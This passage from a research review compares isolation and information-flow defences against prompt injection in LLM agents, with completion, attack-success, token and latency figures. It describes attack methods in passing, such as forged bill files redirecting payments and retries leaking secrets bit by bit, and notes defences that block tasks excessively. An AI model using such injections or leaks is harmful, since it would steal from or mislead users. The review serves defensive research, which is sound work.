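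An unprotected agent also loses tasks when it encounters injections. Under attack, the ordinary GPT-4o planner averaged 72.0%. FIDES with checks averaged 50.2%, almost the same as without an attack. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 34 points to 22, so how many tasks a user loses by choosing FIDES depends partly on how often her agent encounters injections.

### CaMeL on the banking tasks

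Garby and colleagues re-ran CaMeL on newer models in AgentDojo's banking setting. They ran each of the setting's 16 tasks three times without an attack and also paired each task with nine attacks. The rates below are percentages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Model | Completion, no attack | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 ± 23.4 | 71.1 ± 7.7 |
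| CaMeL, no policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 ± 21.4 | 72.2 ± 7.4 |
| CaMeL, with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 30.0 ± 8.1 |
| CaMeL, with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 41.5 ± 7.9 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 ± 18.9 | 65.0 ± 6.7 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 63.4 ± 6.8 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 59.5 ± 6.2 |
| Randori, no endorsements | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 ± 24.2 | 60.2 ± 7.2 |
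| Randori, no endorsements | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 ± 23.3 | 56.2 ± 6.8 |

Without an attack, policies roughly halved CaMeL's completion rate. The intervals are very wide because there are only 16 tasks. CaMeL's true rate with policies could be from 11% to 64%, which overlaps with Randori's range of 56% to 94% on GPT-5.2. The attacked runs are better evidence that the drop is real, because they cover up to 144 task-attack pairs and the intervals with and without policies are far apart. However, many of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish. Its GPT-5.2 rates under attack come from 135 of 432 possible runs without policies and 233 of 432 with them.

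CaMeL with policies completed 37.5% of tasks on both models, equivalent to six out of 16. Costa and colleagues got the same figure in banking for an ordinary planner with checks, on both GPT-4o and o1. The match between them may be a coincidence, since the systems and rules differ, but the fact that the rate did not change with the model suggests that the policies determine it.

Banking is an unfavourable setting for these designs because it has the largest share of data-dependent tasks of the four settings, barely ahead of Slack. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop in Slack for TypeGuard, which enforces flow policies on programs written in Haskell. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Office work contains far fewer data-dependent tasks, so the banking result probably overstates the loss there.

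The policies prevented few attacks in these tests. With policies off, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs on GPT-5.2 and four in 382 on MiMo-v2.5, and none succeeded with policies on. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan written from the user's request would never include, so keeping the planner away from the data is generally enough to stop it. The benchmark's attack text also mostly orders the model to call tools, so the tests include few attacks like quietly changing the account number on a bill, which argument checks are meant to catch.

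### Checking the whole plan before it runs

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a stricter design. The planner writes one complete plan from six kinds of step, and software checks every flow in it before any tool runs. Each step gets a combined label:

```
label(step) = label(condition) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n)
```

The symbol ⊔ denotes the strictest combination of the labels. The condition determines whether the step runs. Each tool has a single minimum trust level, and the combined label must meet it.

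This rule blocks several harmless tasks that other designs allow. Because SPA has one threshold for the whole call, a tool that needs a trusted recipient also rejects the untrusted body of Ana's summary. The rule also blocks a program that creates a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request, because the condition is untrusted. The software can't determine in advance which branch will run, so it checks both and rejects the plan if either contains a forbidden call, even if that branch would never have run.

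Once SPA rejects a plan, its planner cannot look for another route, whereas FIDES allows this. Girrens and Wang designed SPA this way so that a planner cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

Switching on the flow checks cut task completion on AgentDojo without attacks from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of trials stopped at the policy check, and only about 37% reached execution, compared with 81% without the checks. The share of plans that ran fell by about 44 percentage points while completion fell by 24, which suggests that many of the rejected plans would have failed anyway. These results come from one small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and a stronger planner might lose a different share.

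Attacks again rarely succeeded, even without the checks. Four of 949 did, all in the banking task that tells the agent to follow a file's instructions. None succeeded with the checks in place.

SPA also keeps results between requests, with their labels attached. If the agent fetches an invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay on Tuesday, the invoice is still untrusted. In a version of AgentDojo that splits each task over several requests, the checks lowered completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang regard the trade-off as inherent in strong integrity enforcement. To recover some of the lost tasks, they suggest separate labels for each field, separate requirements for each argument, and endorsement after an explicit check.

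### Checking program types

TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also checks code before running it, and its reported drawbacks are much smaller. The agent writes programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which parts of a program may write files or use the network. The program receives secret data in a sealed container and can transform the contents, but the compiler rejects any transformation that could also send them somewhere. When the compiler rejects a program, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

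Writing programs this way raised task completion by 0.8 to 3.7 points over ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, it lowered completion from 43.3% to 41.7%. These comparisons mainly measure whether models can write the required code. The customer-service tools return ordinary records, so a flow policy would have little to block.

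Odersky and colleagues also tested agents on 12 ordinary tasks in a software project, with injections designed to extract passwords and keys. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of runs when these secrets were sealed and 83.3% when they were in plain text. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Sealing data is unlikely to make an agent more capable, and Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's low figure may come from the set-up, since the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

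No secret reached the agent's output in the sealed runs, and legitimate work on secrets was still possible. A trusted model without tools can summarise a confidential report, and the user can read the summary in a channel that the agent cannot see. This task is easier than the bill because the secret never has to go to an outsider or determine a payment. TACIT limits what the agent can do under the influence of untrusted text but does not prevent that influence, so an agent with permission to pay bills might still pay a forged one.

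On AgentDojo's own tasks, which allow a closer comparison, TACIT blocked all but one injection across the four settings, and Odersky and colleagues describe its completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. This suggests that the two systems reduce task completion by roughly similar amounts on these tasks, even though the differences on the other benchmarks were small.

### Rehearsal and endorsement in Randori

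Randori also has its planner write a whole program in advance, and programs often fail the first time. An error message from a live run may contain untrusted data, so reading it taints the planner and the next program it writes. CaMeL restarts its interpreter for each attempt and censors the error messages. Garby and colleagues object that the planner can still detect whether a policy blocked the attempt. If the policy's decision depends on a secret, each retry can leak one bit, so enough retries can leak the whole secret.

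An alternative is for the planner to rehearse by running its program against an invented bank account, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder sentence. No outsider wrote any of this data, so the planner can read the errors and revise its program without becoming tainted. It then writes a final version, which runs once on the real data. Limiting the program to one live run also prevents a retry from making the same payment twice.

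The rehearsal catches ordinary programming mistakes but does not raise policy violations. A payment that the policy forbids therefore fails only in the live run, when the planner can no longer change the program. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the label checks during the rehearsal, which would let the planner fix some of these failures before the live run.

Rehearsal does not make the bill payable, since the account number still comes from an untrusted file. For this the planner writes an endorsement into the program in advance:

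```
bill   = read_file("bill.txt")
payee  = quarantined_model("Extract the account number", bill)
amount = quarantined_model("Extract the amount", bill)
send_money(to=endorse(payee), amount=amount)
```

The check on the payee then passes. An injection in the bill cannot add its own endorsements unless an earlier endorsement has already relabelled the injected text. If a program turned untrusted text into code and ran it, everything the code produced would keep the untrusted label, even if the code endorsed it.

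Endorsement changes how much data is trusted but does not change who may read it. Garby and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that endorsement cannot leak secret data. The payment to the sister would still fail, because the planner cannot add her to the permitted readers of the dentist's record.

Removing endorsements lowered task completion less under attack, by about 3 points on both models, perhaps because an injection often replaces the text that the endorsement was meant to make usable. Endorsement explains only part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL. On MiMo-v2.5, Randori's completion rate was 27 points higher than that of CaMeL with policies, and still 17 points higher without endorsements.

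Much of the remainder may come from looser rules. Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that its rules are less strict. For example, Randori's rule for scheduled payments requires a trusted amount but not a trusted payee. The two systems also differ in their prompts, programming languages and error handling. Randori's 75% therefore doesn't measure what CaMeL would achieve by adding endorsements alone.

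The benchmark provides little evidence of how much endorsements weaken security. In both successful attacks on Randori, a forged file redirected a payment. Both occurred with GPT-5.2, which Garby and colleagues did not run without endorsements. With the other two models, no attack succeeded with or without endorsements. Even resisting every attack in the 47 harder pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

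A plan without endorsements has to comply with the policies even when an attacker controls the planner completely. If the plan includes endorsements, the integrity guarantee no longer covers the values the planner endorsed, and the basic design doesn't limit how many it can endorse. The bound on influence from yes-or-no answers and short menus doesn't apply either, because an endorsed value such as an account number can be any string. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies the trust, since asking an agent to pay the bill in a file means accepting the file's contents. But the user agreed to pay the bill she believed was in the file, and the agent can't check whether the file contains that bill.

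## Agents that must watch a screen

The tools described so far have fixed meanings. A call to `send_money` pays someone, so a flow policy can check the payee before the call runs. Computer-use agents instead operate a browser or desktop as a person does, by clicking at screen positions, typing and scrolling. They can therefore use programs that offer no tools for agents, but it is hard to tell from an action what it will do. `click(412, 230)` could open a menu, accept a privacy notice or delete an account, depending on what is at that position. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, point out that even the software running the agent can't predict the effect of a click, because scripts on the page and the website's servers determine what the click does.

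Labels are also harder to assign. FIDES can label an email by its sender, but a shop's web page puts the shop's own buttons next to strangers' reviews. The browser reports only which site each part of the page came from, and a screenshot lacks even that information.

An agent's next step normally depends on what the screen shows. According to *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), most web agents look at the page again before every action, which exposes the planner to whatever strangers have written there. A strictly isolated planner avoids this exposure but has to decide where to click without seeing the screen.

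### Planning for every screen in advance

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to work this way. The planner writes a complete program before any model looks at the screen, and a quarantined vision model does the looking while the program runs. The planner's instructions tell it to build the program from a repeated pattern:

- **Observe.** The vision model describes the current screen, or software lists the elements on the page.
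- **Verify.** A second quarantined call compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a website is open in the browser", and the interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
- **Act.** The vision model finds the position of a button or field, and the program clicks or types there.

One test task is to browse the natural products database. A much shortened plan might begin like this:

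```
screen  = describe_screen("Is a browser open, and on what page?")
on_site = verify(screen, "A website is open in the browser")
if on_site:
    box = find("the website's own search field")
    click(box)
    type_text("natural products")
else:
    open_browser()
```

The planner never receives information about which branch ran or where the search field was. Text on the page can't add a step, because the program is already complete.

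The planner has to write a fallback for every situation it can foresee, including closed browsers, cookie notices and clicks that miss. This makes its programs much longer than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. The table gives averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
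| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt. On AgentDojo, 79% of the branch conditions depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter. With the full instructions for computer use, only 9% do, and about 24 branches per plan depend on what a quarantined model reports. False observations can therefore still change which of its branches a plan follows.

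The plan limits the harm, since a program without a payment step can't make a payment. Flow policies would normally limit it further, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click has no meaning that a policy could check. Instead, they had other models cross-check the observations. With up to five attempts per task, these checks raised false alarms on three or four of 17 harmless tasks, depending on the version, and each version caught only about half of the attacks in a small test. The completion rates below include neither policies nor cross-checks, so they measure the effect of blind planning alone.

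FIDES needed a change to work on a screen. It plans one step at a time and normally hides the answer to a check from its planner, so the planner could not choose a branch. Foerster and colleagues let the planner read yes-or-no answers and capped how often it could reuse a variable. On 60 tasks, this version solved 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% in five, close to CaMeL's 41.7% and 65.0%, but it used far more tokens.

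### One attempt and several attempts on OSWorld

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Scripts score 339 of the tasks, and the other 30 count as successes by default.

Foerster and colleagues gave three unprotected agents one attempt of at most 15 steps at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the scored tasks, the open model OpenCUA-32B solved 76, and the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 60. They then used these solved tasks as the test sets for the isolated agents, as the matching counts for each application in the paper's tables confirm. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that an isolated agent solved in at least one attempt.

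| Test set | Model reading the screen | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks UI-TARS had solved | UI-TARS | 41.7 | 58.3 | 65.0 |
| The same 60 | OpenCUA | 36.7 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| The same 60 | Claude | 38.3 | 55.0 | 68.3 |
| 76 tasks OpenCUA had solved | OpenCUA | 28.9 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| 109 tasks Claude had solved | Claude | 28.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| All 339 scored tasks | UI-TARS | 15.0 | 22.7 | – |

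According to the paper's abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This is the 56.9% in the table, which compares five isolated attempts with one unprotected attempt. With one attempt each, the design retains 28.4%.

That lower figure understates how much performance isolation retains. The unprotected agent would probably fail some of the 109 tasks on a second attempt, and the isolated agent gets no credit for solving tasks outside that set.

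The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. This figure compares the isolated agent, which solved 107 of all 369 tasks in three attempts, with unprotected UI-TARS, which solved 90 in one. Both counts include the 30 automatic successes. When each agent had one attempt at the scored tasks, the isolated agent solved 51, 15% fewer than the 60 that unprotected UI-TARS solved.

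Even this comparison favours isolation, because UI-TARS worked alone in the unprotected runs but in the isolated agent only read the screen for a much stronger planner, apparently GPT-5. An unprotected agent built on a strong model is a better baseline. Unprotected Claude solved 109 of the 339 scored tasks in one attempt and the isolated agent solved 51, or 47% as many. The two used different models to read the screen, but that seems to matter little, judging by the first three rows of the table. The best estimate from these data is therefore probably that isolation loses about half the tasks an unprotected agent would solve.

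The loss could be larger without the 15-step limit, which Foerster and colleagues set to save time and money. They cite a published result of 58.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 50 steps, compared with 37.7% in their own runs. The isolated agent scored 22.0% on a single attempt, counted the same way, with the automatic successes included.

Extra attempts help a lot on the benchmark. Foerster and colleagues report almost 73% success for a Claude-based agent given twenty attempts, though they note that this measure assumes something can pick out the successful one. They add that the planner writes each plan without knowing how earlier ones failed, so an agent could generate several plans in parallel or merge them into one larger plan. A benchmark can start every attempt from the same state, but on a user's own computer, if the first attempt sends the wrong email, a correct second one doesn't undo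 it.

### Instructions and planners

Better planning instructions made the largest measured difference. With a basic prompt, the isolated agent solved 4 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in one attempt and 11 (18.3%) in three. With the full instructions, it solved 25 in one attempt and 35 (58.3%) in three. The full instructions added the observe-verify-act pattern, the verification call, and standard routines for situations such as dismissing cookie notices and checking whether a browser is open. These were all added together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

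Some of the gain may be specific to OSWorld. Foerster and colleagues derived the pattern from plans that had succeeded there, and they drew some of their advice on navigating websites from the natural products task. They did not report a test on a separate benchmark.

The paper also compares nine planners on 17 tasks. Within five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 tasks, Grok-4 solved 10, and no other planner solved more than 6. On the first attempt, GPT-5 solved only 3, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 each. GPT-5 gained more from retries, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write nearly the same plan again. The paper concludes that the planner's quality determines performance, but with five attempts a planner also benefits from varying its plans. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may anticipate more situations.

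### How predictable a screen is

Foerster and colleagues argue that screen tasks are often less data-dependent than they look, and the formal definition given earlier partly supports them. Clicking whatever `find` returns counts as the same call wherever the button is, so a changed layout doesn't make a task data-dependent. A cookie notice does change which calls are correct, but it either appears or doesn't, and a program can cover both cases.

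A blind planner can also fail because it doesn't know the website, as in the natural products task. The task starts on drugs.com, and the right page is several clicks down, in a list of drugs by category. Foerster and colleagues count the task as data-independent because the same clicks work every time. Their definition requires only that a correct list of actions exists, not that the planner knows enough about the site to write it.

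Knowledge of the application could fix this kind of failure without showing the planner any untrusted data. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes an agent that explores a website in advance and stores a map of its pages and controls. A planner then uses the map to write a program for each new task. This design is meant for efficiency, and an isolated agent could not copy it directly, because when a program fails, the agent goes back to reading the page and reacting to it, which would expose the planner to untrusted data. The explorer would also have to keep strangers' text out of the map.

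*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends planning the whole task in advance on rigidly structured sites, such as online shops and business software. For less predictable software, such as cloud management consoles and the dashboards of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, it recommends checking the page before every step.

The OSWorld results vary in a similar way. In three attempts, the isolated agent solved 10 of 18 tasks in the code editor VS Code, but only 6 of 46 spreadsheet tasks and 11 of 100 tasks that span several programs. The planner's inability to see the screen can't be the whole explanation, since unprotected UI-TARS solved only 3 spreadsheet tasks and 3 multi-program tasks in its single attempt. Vague requests are also hard to plan for. If the user asks only to "increase font here", the planner has to guess which program is open and what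 "here" means, and write a separate branch for each possibility.

### Showing the planner part of the screen

Much of a web page comes from the site's owner, and a planner could safely read that part. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace only the untrusted parts, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The planner receives the rest of the page and runs in its ordinary loop. It can query a quarantined model about the hidden content, but that model can return only yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

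On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, masking did not reduce completion for any of three models. On 41 kinds of GitLab task, it reduced completion somewhat. Agents declared four kinds unsolvable, all of which required free text from a masked element, such as the email address of a project's most active contributor. Allowing text answers after user approval restored completion to the undefended level.

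Zverev and colleagues measured a much larger loss from the same method on their own benchmark of 28 linked websites and 56 tasks. Their agent, SPIDES, hides private as well as untrusted content in variables that work like those in FIDES. The completion rates below are percentages calculated from the paper's separate figures for data-dependent and data-independent tasks.

| Model | Ordinary agent | SPIDES | Untrusted Content Masking |
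|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 86.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 82.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 48.9 |

SPIDES lost between 5 and 11 points on the first three models. On the two Opus models, the provider's safety filters blocked some of the ordinary agent's responses to attachments containing passwords or phishing messages. Hiding the attachments avoided some of these blocks, so the Opus results are weak evidence of how much isolation lowers scores.

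The SPIDES rates also assume that the user approves every request. Because the effect of a click is uncertain, SPIDES treats any click on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, as potentially consequential. Once the planner has read untrusted text, the user must approve every such click.

SPIDES had completion rates of 92.0% to 98.7% on the 15 data-dependent tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the heavy losses on such tasks reported earlier, because these tasks were probably easy. The ordinary agent completed all of them on two of the five models and 98.7% on a third. The tasks also all ran in what the paper calls their negative version, presumably one in which the condition for acting is false, in which case an agent could pass by correctly doing nothing.

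Both masking designs work best when website owners mark which parts of their pages are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 short rules per site to do this by hand. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, objects that owners can't label everything, because advertisers and other third parties add content while the page loads. Iqbal's agent, INTACT, tracks which script created or changed each element. Its planner receives one element per call, along with the steps chosen so far, so text in one element can't cause a click on another. For the same reason, it can't compare two elements, such as the prices of two flights.

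Iqbal reports that this loses functionality on 40 of 1,091 tasks on real web pages, or 3.7%. In those 40, a language model judged the ordinary planner's choice of elements adequate and INTACT's inadequate. It judged the reverse in ten others. But it reached a verdict on both plans for only 611 tasks, and the 40 are 6.5% of those. Each plan covered a single page, the agent never carried the plans out, and the same model wrote and judged them, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how many tasks would fail in use.

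*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reverses the masking for whole desktops. Its agent, SA-CUA, starts with the content of every window hidden and reveals only the parts that fixed rules identify as trusted, so a gap in the rules reduces functionality but not security. The rules work on the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. The planner may click only in trusted regions.

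SA-CUA can also endorse a hidden value without asking the user. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. A component that hasn't seen the post uses trusted sources to work out which names to expect, and ordinary software checks whether the hidden name matches. An attacker can make this check fail but can't make it accept an arbitrary name.

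With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks on a benchmark that mixes websites with desktop programs, while the blind design of Foerster and colleagues completed 18.5%. Part of that gap may come from the planner, because a 27-billion-parameter model is a weak choice for the blind design, which depends heavily on foreseeing every screen. SA-CUA also asks the user to refine vague requests before it starts, which removes some starting states that a blind planner would have to guess.

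## Extra model calls, tokens and waiting time

The isolated agent of Foerster and colleagues writes long plans for screen tasks. The user pays for every line, including the fallbacks that never run, and waits while the model writes them. Providers bill by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Writing is also slower than reading, because a model produces its output one token at a time. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured delay and energy use rising in proportion to output, though it covers general defences for language models, not isolated agents.

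### Where the extra work comes from

An isolated planner needs a longer prompt because it has to explain how variables work and when to call the quarantined model. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes PFI, a step-by-step agent much like FIDES, and attributes most of PFI's extra tokens to the quarantined model's prompt, the tool results that model reads and the answers it returns.

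Failures add model calls. When PFI's quarantined model could not answer a question about a shell command's output, the planner could not see why. It treated the failure as a fixable problem, such as a missing file, and kept trying other commands. Refused calls and crashed programs can also lead to more queries.

Isolated agents can be slower because they work in sequence. Many models can request several tool calls in one reply, but Costa and colleagues built FIDES to run one call at a time and query the model again after each. Some designs also call additional models to check the quarantined model's output.

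### Planning once and replanning at every step

The price of an extra call depends on how much the planner rereads each time. Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let h be the number of tokens that each step adds to the conversation. After step k, a planner that works step by step reads P + kh tokens, so over n steps it reads

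```
(P + h) + (P + 2h) + … + (P + nh)  =  nP + h·n(n+1)/2
```

The opening query adds another P tokens. A planner that writes its whole program in advance processes P tokens only once, so with q quarantined calls of r tokens each, the total is P + qr tokens.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the prompt has 5,000 tokens, each step adds 500 and the task takes 20 steps. The step-by-step agent reads 205,000 tokens in total. The agent that plans once reads the prompt once and makes ten quarantined calls of 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 25,000. If the steps and quarantined calls double, the step-by-step agent reads 610,000 tokens and the agent that plans once reads 45,000. The step-by-step total nearly triples because the agent rereads the growing history at every step, and that part of the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

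An unprotected agent also replans at every step, so replanning alone does not make FIDES use more computation. Hiding a long email behind a variable name even reduces h. But FIDES usually takes more steps, and each step lengthens every later query.

Planning once saves fewer tokens on short tasks. With the same invented numbers, a three-step task uses 18,000 tokens step by step and 9,000 with one plan and two quarantined calls. If the plan needs 10,000 tokens of extra instructions, its total rises to 19,000, which is more than the step-by-step total. This may help explain why CaMeL used so many tokens on AgentDojo, where tasks are short. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task. Those counts leave out the tool descriptions, which an ordinary agent rereads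 at every step, so they may overstate the gap.

### Token counts on screen tasks

Screen tasks take many more steps, and the two ways of planning differ greatly in token use on them. Foerster and colleagues counted tokens on 17 OSWorld tasks, with GPT-5 as the planner in the isolated agents. Each multiple is an isolated agent's total tokens divided by the unprotected agent's total.

| Agent | Input tokens | Output tokens | Multiple | Cost |
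|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.80 million | 13,000 | 1 | not priced |
| CaMeL, planning once | 2.95 million | 456,000 | 1.88 | $5.40 |
| CaMeL with a check against the page's structure | 8.44 million | 606,000 | 4.99 | $11.57 |
| CaMeL with a consensus check by other models | 10.93 million | 982,000 | 6.57 | $18.37 |
| FIDES, replanning | 51.72 million | 1,875,000 | 29.6 | $76.07 |

The costs exclude the vision model UI-TARS, which ran on the researchers' own machines. The unprotected agent used only UI-TARS, so these figures can't show how many times more expensive an isolated agent is.

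FIDES used about 16 times as many tokens as CaMeL because its planner reread the history after every call. It also made many calls because observing, verifying and acting are separate calls. Foerster and colleagues therefore allowed it up to 70, compared with 15 steps for the unprotected agents. With the invented values of P and h, going from 15 steps to 70 in the formula multiplies the tokens read by almost 12.

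The multiples in the table probably overstate the extra computation in a single attempt, because the isolated agents had up to five attempts at each task and the unprotected agent apparently had one. If all five attempts ran every time, one CaMeL attempt used about 0.4 times as many tokens as the unprotected run, and one FIDES attempt used about six times as many. The comparison between CaMeL and FIDES is more reliable because both had up to five attempts.

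The multiple of 1.88 also combines input and output tokens. CaMeL used 1.6 times as many input tokens as the unprotected agent but 35 times as many output tokens, mostly in the long plans. Because output tokens are slower and more expensive, the multiple understates the extra money and time that planning once requires.

### What rule checks add

Ordinary software can check a rule in a few milliseconds. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) measured 8.2 milliseconds per step for ConLeash, which compares each tool call with permissions the user has already given. Over 70 calls, that is about 0.6 seconds, less than many single model calls take. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), enforces its rules inside the operating system and takes about 21 milliseconds to attach at the start of a session.

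A rule-based system still uses extra tokens when its rules can't settle a case and it calls a model. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's file operations and network requests. Its file isolation adds about 1.9 milliseconds per operation, and its rules use no tokens. But its model calls on undecided cases raised token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and by 33.6% under attack.

Having a model write the rules is also slow. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) compares two versions of Progent, a system that checks tool calls against a set of rules. The checks added very little time when people wrote the rules by hand, but when a model wrote them, Progent took about as long as designs that restructure the whole agent.

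### Time and money in two isolated agents

*IsolateGPT* (2024) describes an agent that gives every app its own model and memory and passes requests between apps through a central hub. This design separates apps from one another, whereas PFI separates the planner from untrusted data. The table gives average seconds per query or task. PFI's averages are geometric means, which give less weight to very slow runs.

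| Agent and test | Model | Ordinary agent | Isolated agent | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT, no app needed | GPT-4 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| IsolateGPT, one app | GPT-4 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
| IsolateGPT, several apps | GPT-4 | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |
| IsolateGPT, apps that work together | GPT-4 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |
| PFI, AgentDojo | probably GPT-4o | 5.5 | 8.9 | 63% |
| PFI, shell commands | probably GPT-4o | 3.2 | 9.9 | 215% |

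Nearly all the waiting in IsolateGPT was for models, since running the apps took only a few milliseconds. When a query needed several apps, about 80% of the extra time went on planning and memory lookups for the individual apps, and 17% on the same work in the hub. With ten or more apps, the average query took 127 seconds instead of 58. The tests restarted every app for each query, which a system in daily use would not have to do.

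IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as the ordinary agent on a tenth of the queries. PFI raised the cost of an AgentDojo task from 1.6 to 3.0 cents, and of a shell task from 0.8 to 2.9 cents. The increase was larger for shell tasks because the planner kept retrying after its questions went unanswered. These increases are small per task but would be noticeable to a company that runs millions of tasks.

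*AttriGuard* (2026) reports far longer delays for CaMeL and for IPIGuard, another isolated design. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, with attacks present, both took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent. AttriGuard, which uses extra model calls to work out what caused each tool call, took 32 to 41 seconds, or about three times the undefended time, so CaMeL must have needed at least a minute or two per task. Using less than three times the tokens would not normally cause such a delay, so failed programs or the test set-up may account for part of it. Because the paper presents a rival defence, its researchers also had little reason to tune CaMeL for speed.

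Token counts are therefore a poor guide to waiting time. The isolated planner in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) used less than half as many tokens as Progent on AgentDojo, yet took longer. A short running time can also mean that the agent refused tasks early, leaving the user to do the work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that Progent finished in less than 85% of the undefended agent's time, and attributes such savings to excessive blocking.

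### Which costs can shrink

Caching saves the most money with replanning. Providers can store the results of processing a text and charge less when the next query begins with the same text. In the 20-step example, 195,000 of the 205,000 tokens are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price (again an invented figure), the bill would be the same as for 29,500 new tokens, not much more than the 25,000 for a single plan. About 97% of the tokens FIDES used on screen tasks were input, so caching could cut its bill sharply. The user would still have to wait for the same number of queries.

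Switching to a cheaper model lowers the cost of isolated and ordinary agents by the same proportion. *IsolateGPT* reports that a 2024 version of GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much as the GPT-4 version used in its tests, but the isolated agent still costs 1.85 times as much as the ordinary one. To narrow that gap, a designer has to use a cheaper model only for the extra work. This should help PFI, where the quarantined model causes most of the increase. It would help CaMeL less on screen tasks, because the planner accounts for $3.90 of the $5.40 and a weaker planner solves fewer tasks. With the consensus check, verification by other models accounts for $12.97 of the $18.37, so cheaper checkers could save more there.

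Splitting the work between different models does not necessarily reduce quality. *ACE* (2025) describes an agent that writes a plan with imaginary apps, then uses a second model to match each one to an installed app. The agent succeeded on 47.2% of test cases with GPT-4o in both roles, and on 75.2% when the smaller o3-mini did the matching. *ACE* does not report running times or prices, so it is unknown whether using the smaller model saved time or money.

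**Batching** saves tokens and waiting time. PFI's planner can request several fields in one query, such as the ages and email addresses of two people, while the published FIDES requests one answer at a time. Batching weakens security when a batch mixes sources. If the quarantined model reads ten emails together, an injection in one can distort its answers about the other nine. The combined answer also takes the strictest label in the batch, which could block a later call that separate queries would have allowed.

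Better error messages could prevent some pointless retries. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* suggests letting the quarantined model send the planner one of a few fixed messages indicating whether a retry makes sense. An attacker who controls the hidden text could then choose the message. This influence is small, but a system like *Trident* would have to count it against its budget.

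Some of the overhead comes from the design itself. If a task requires understanding untrusted text that the planner may not read, another model has to read it, and any tool call that depends on the answer must wait. ACE avoids this extra call by never showing an app's output to a model, but then the agent can't summarise an email. A planner that can't see the screen also uses tokens writing instructions for situations that never arise. Users add further delay when they have to answer permission requests, which the IsolateGPT timings leave out because the tests granted every request automatically.

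## How many confirmation prompts arise and how designs reduce them

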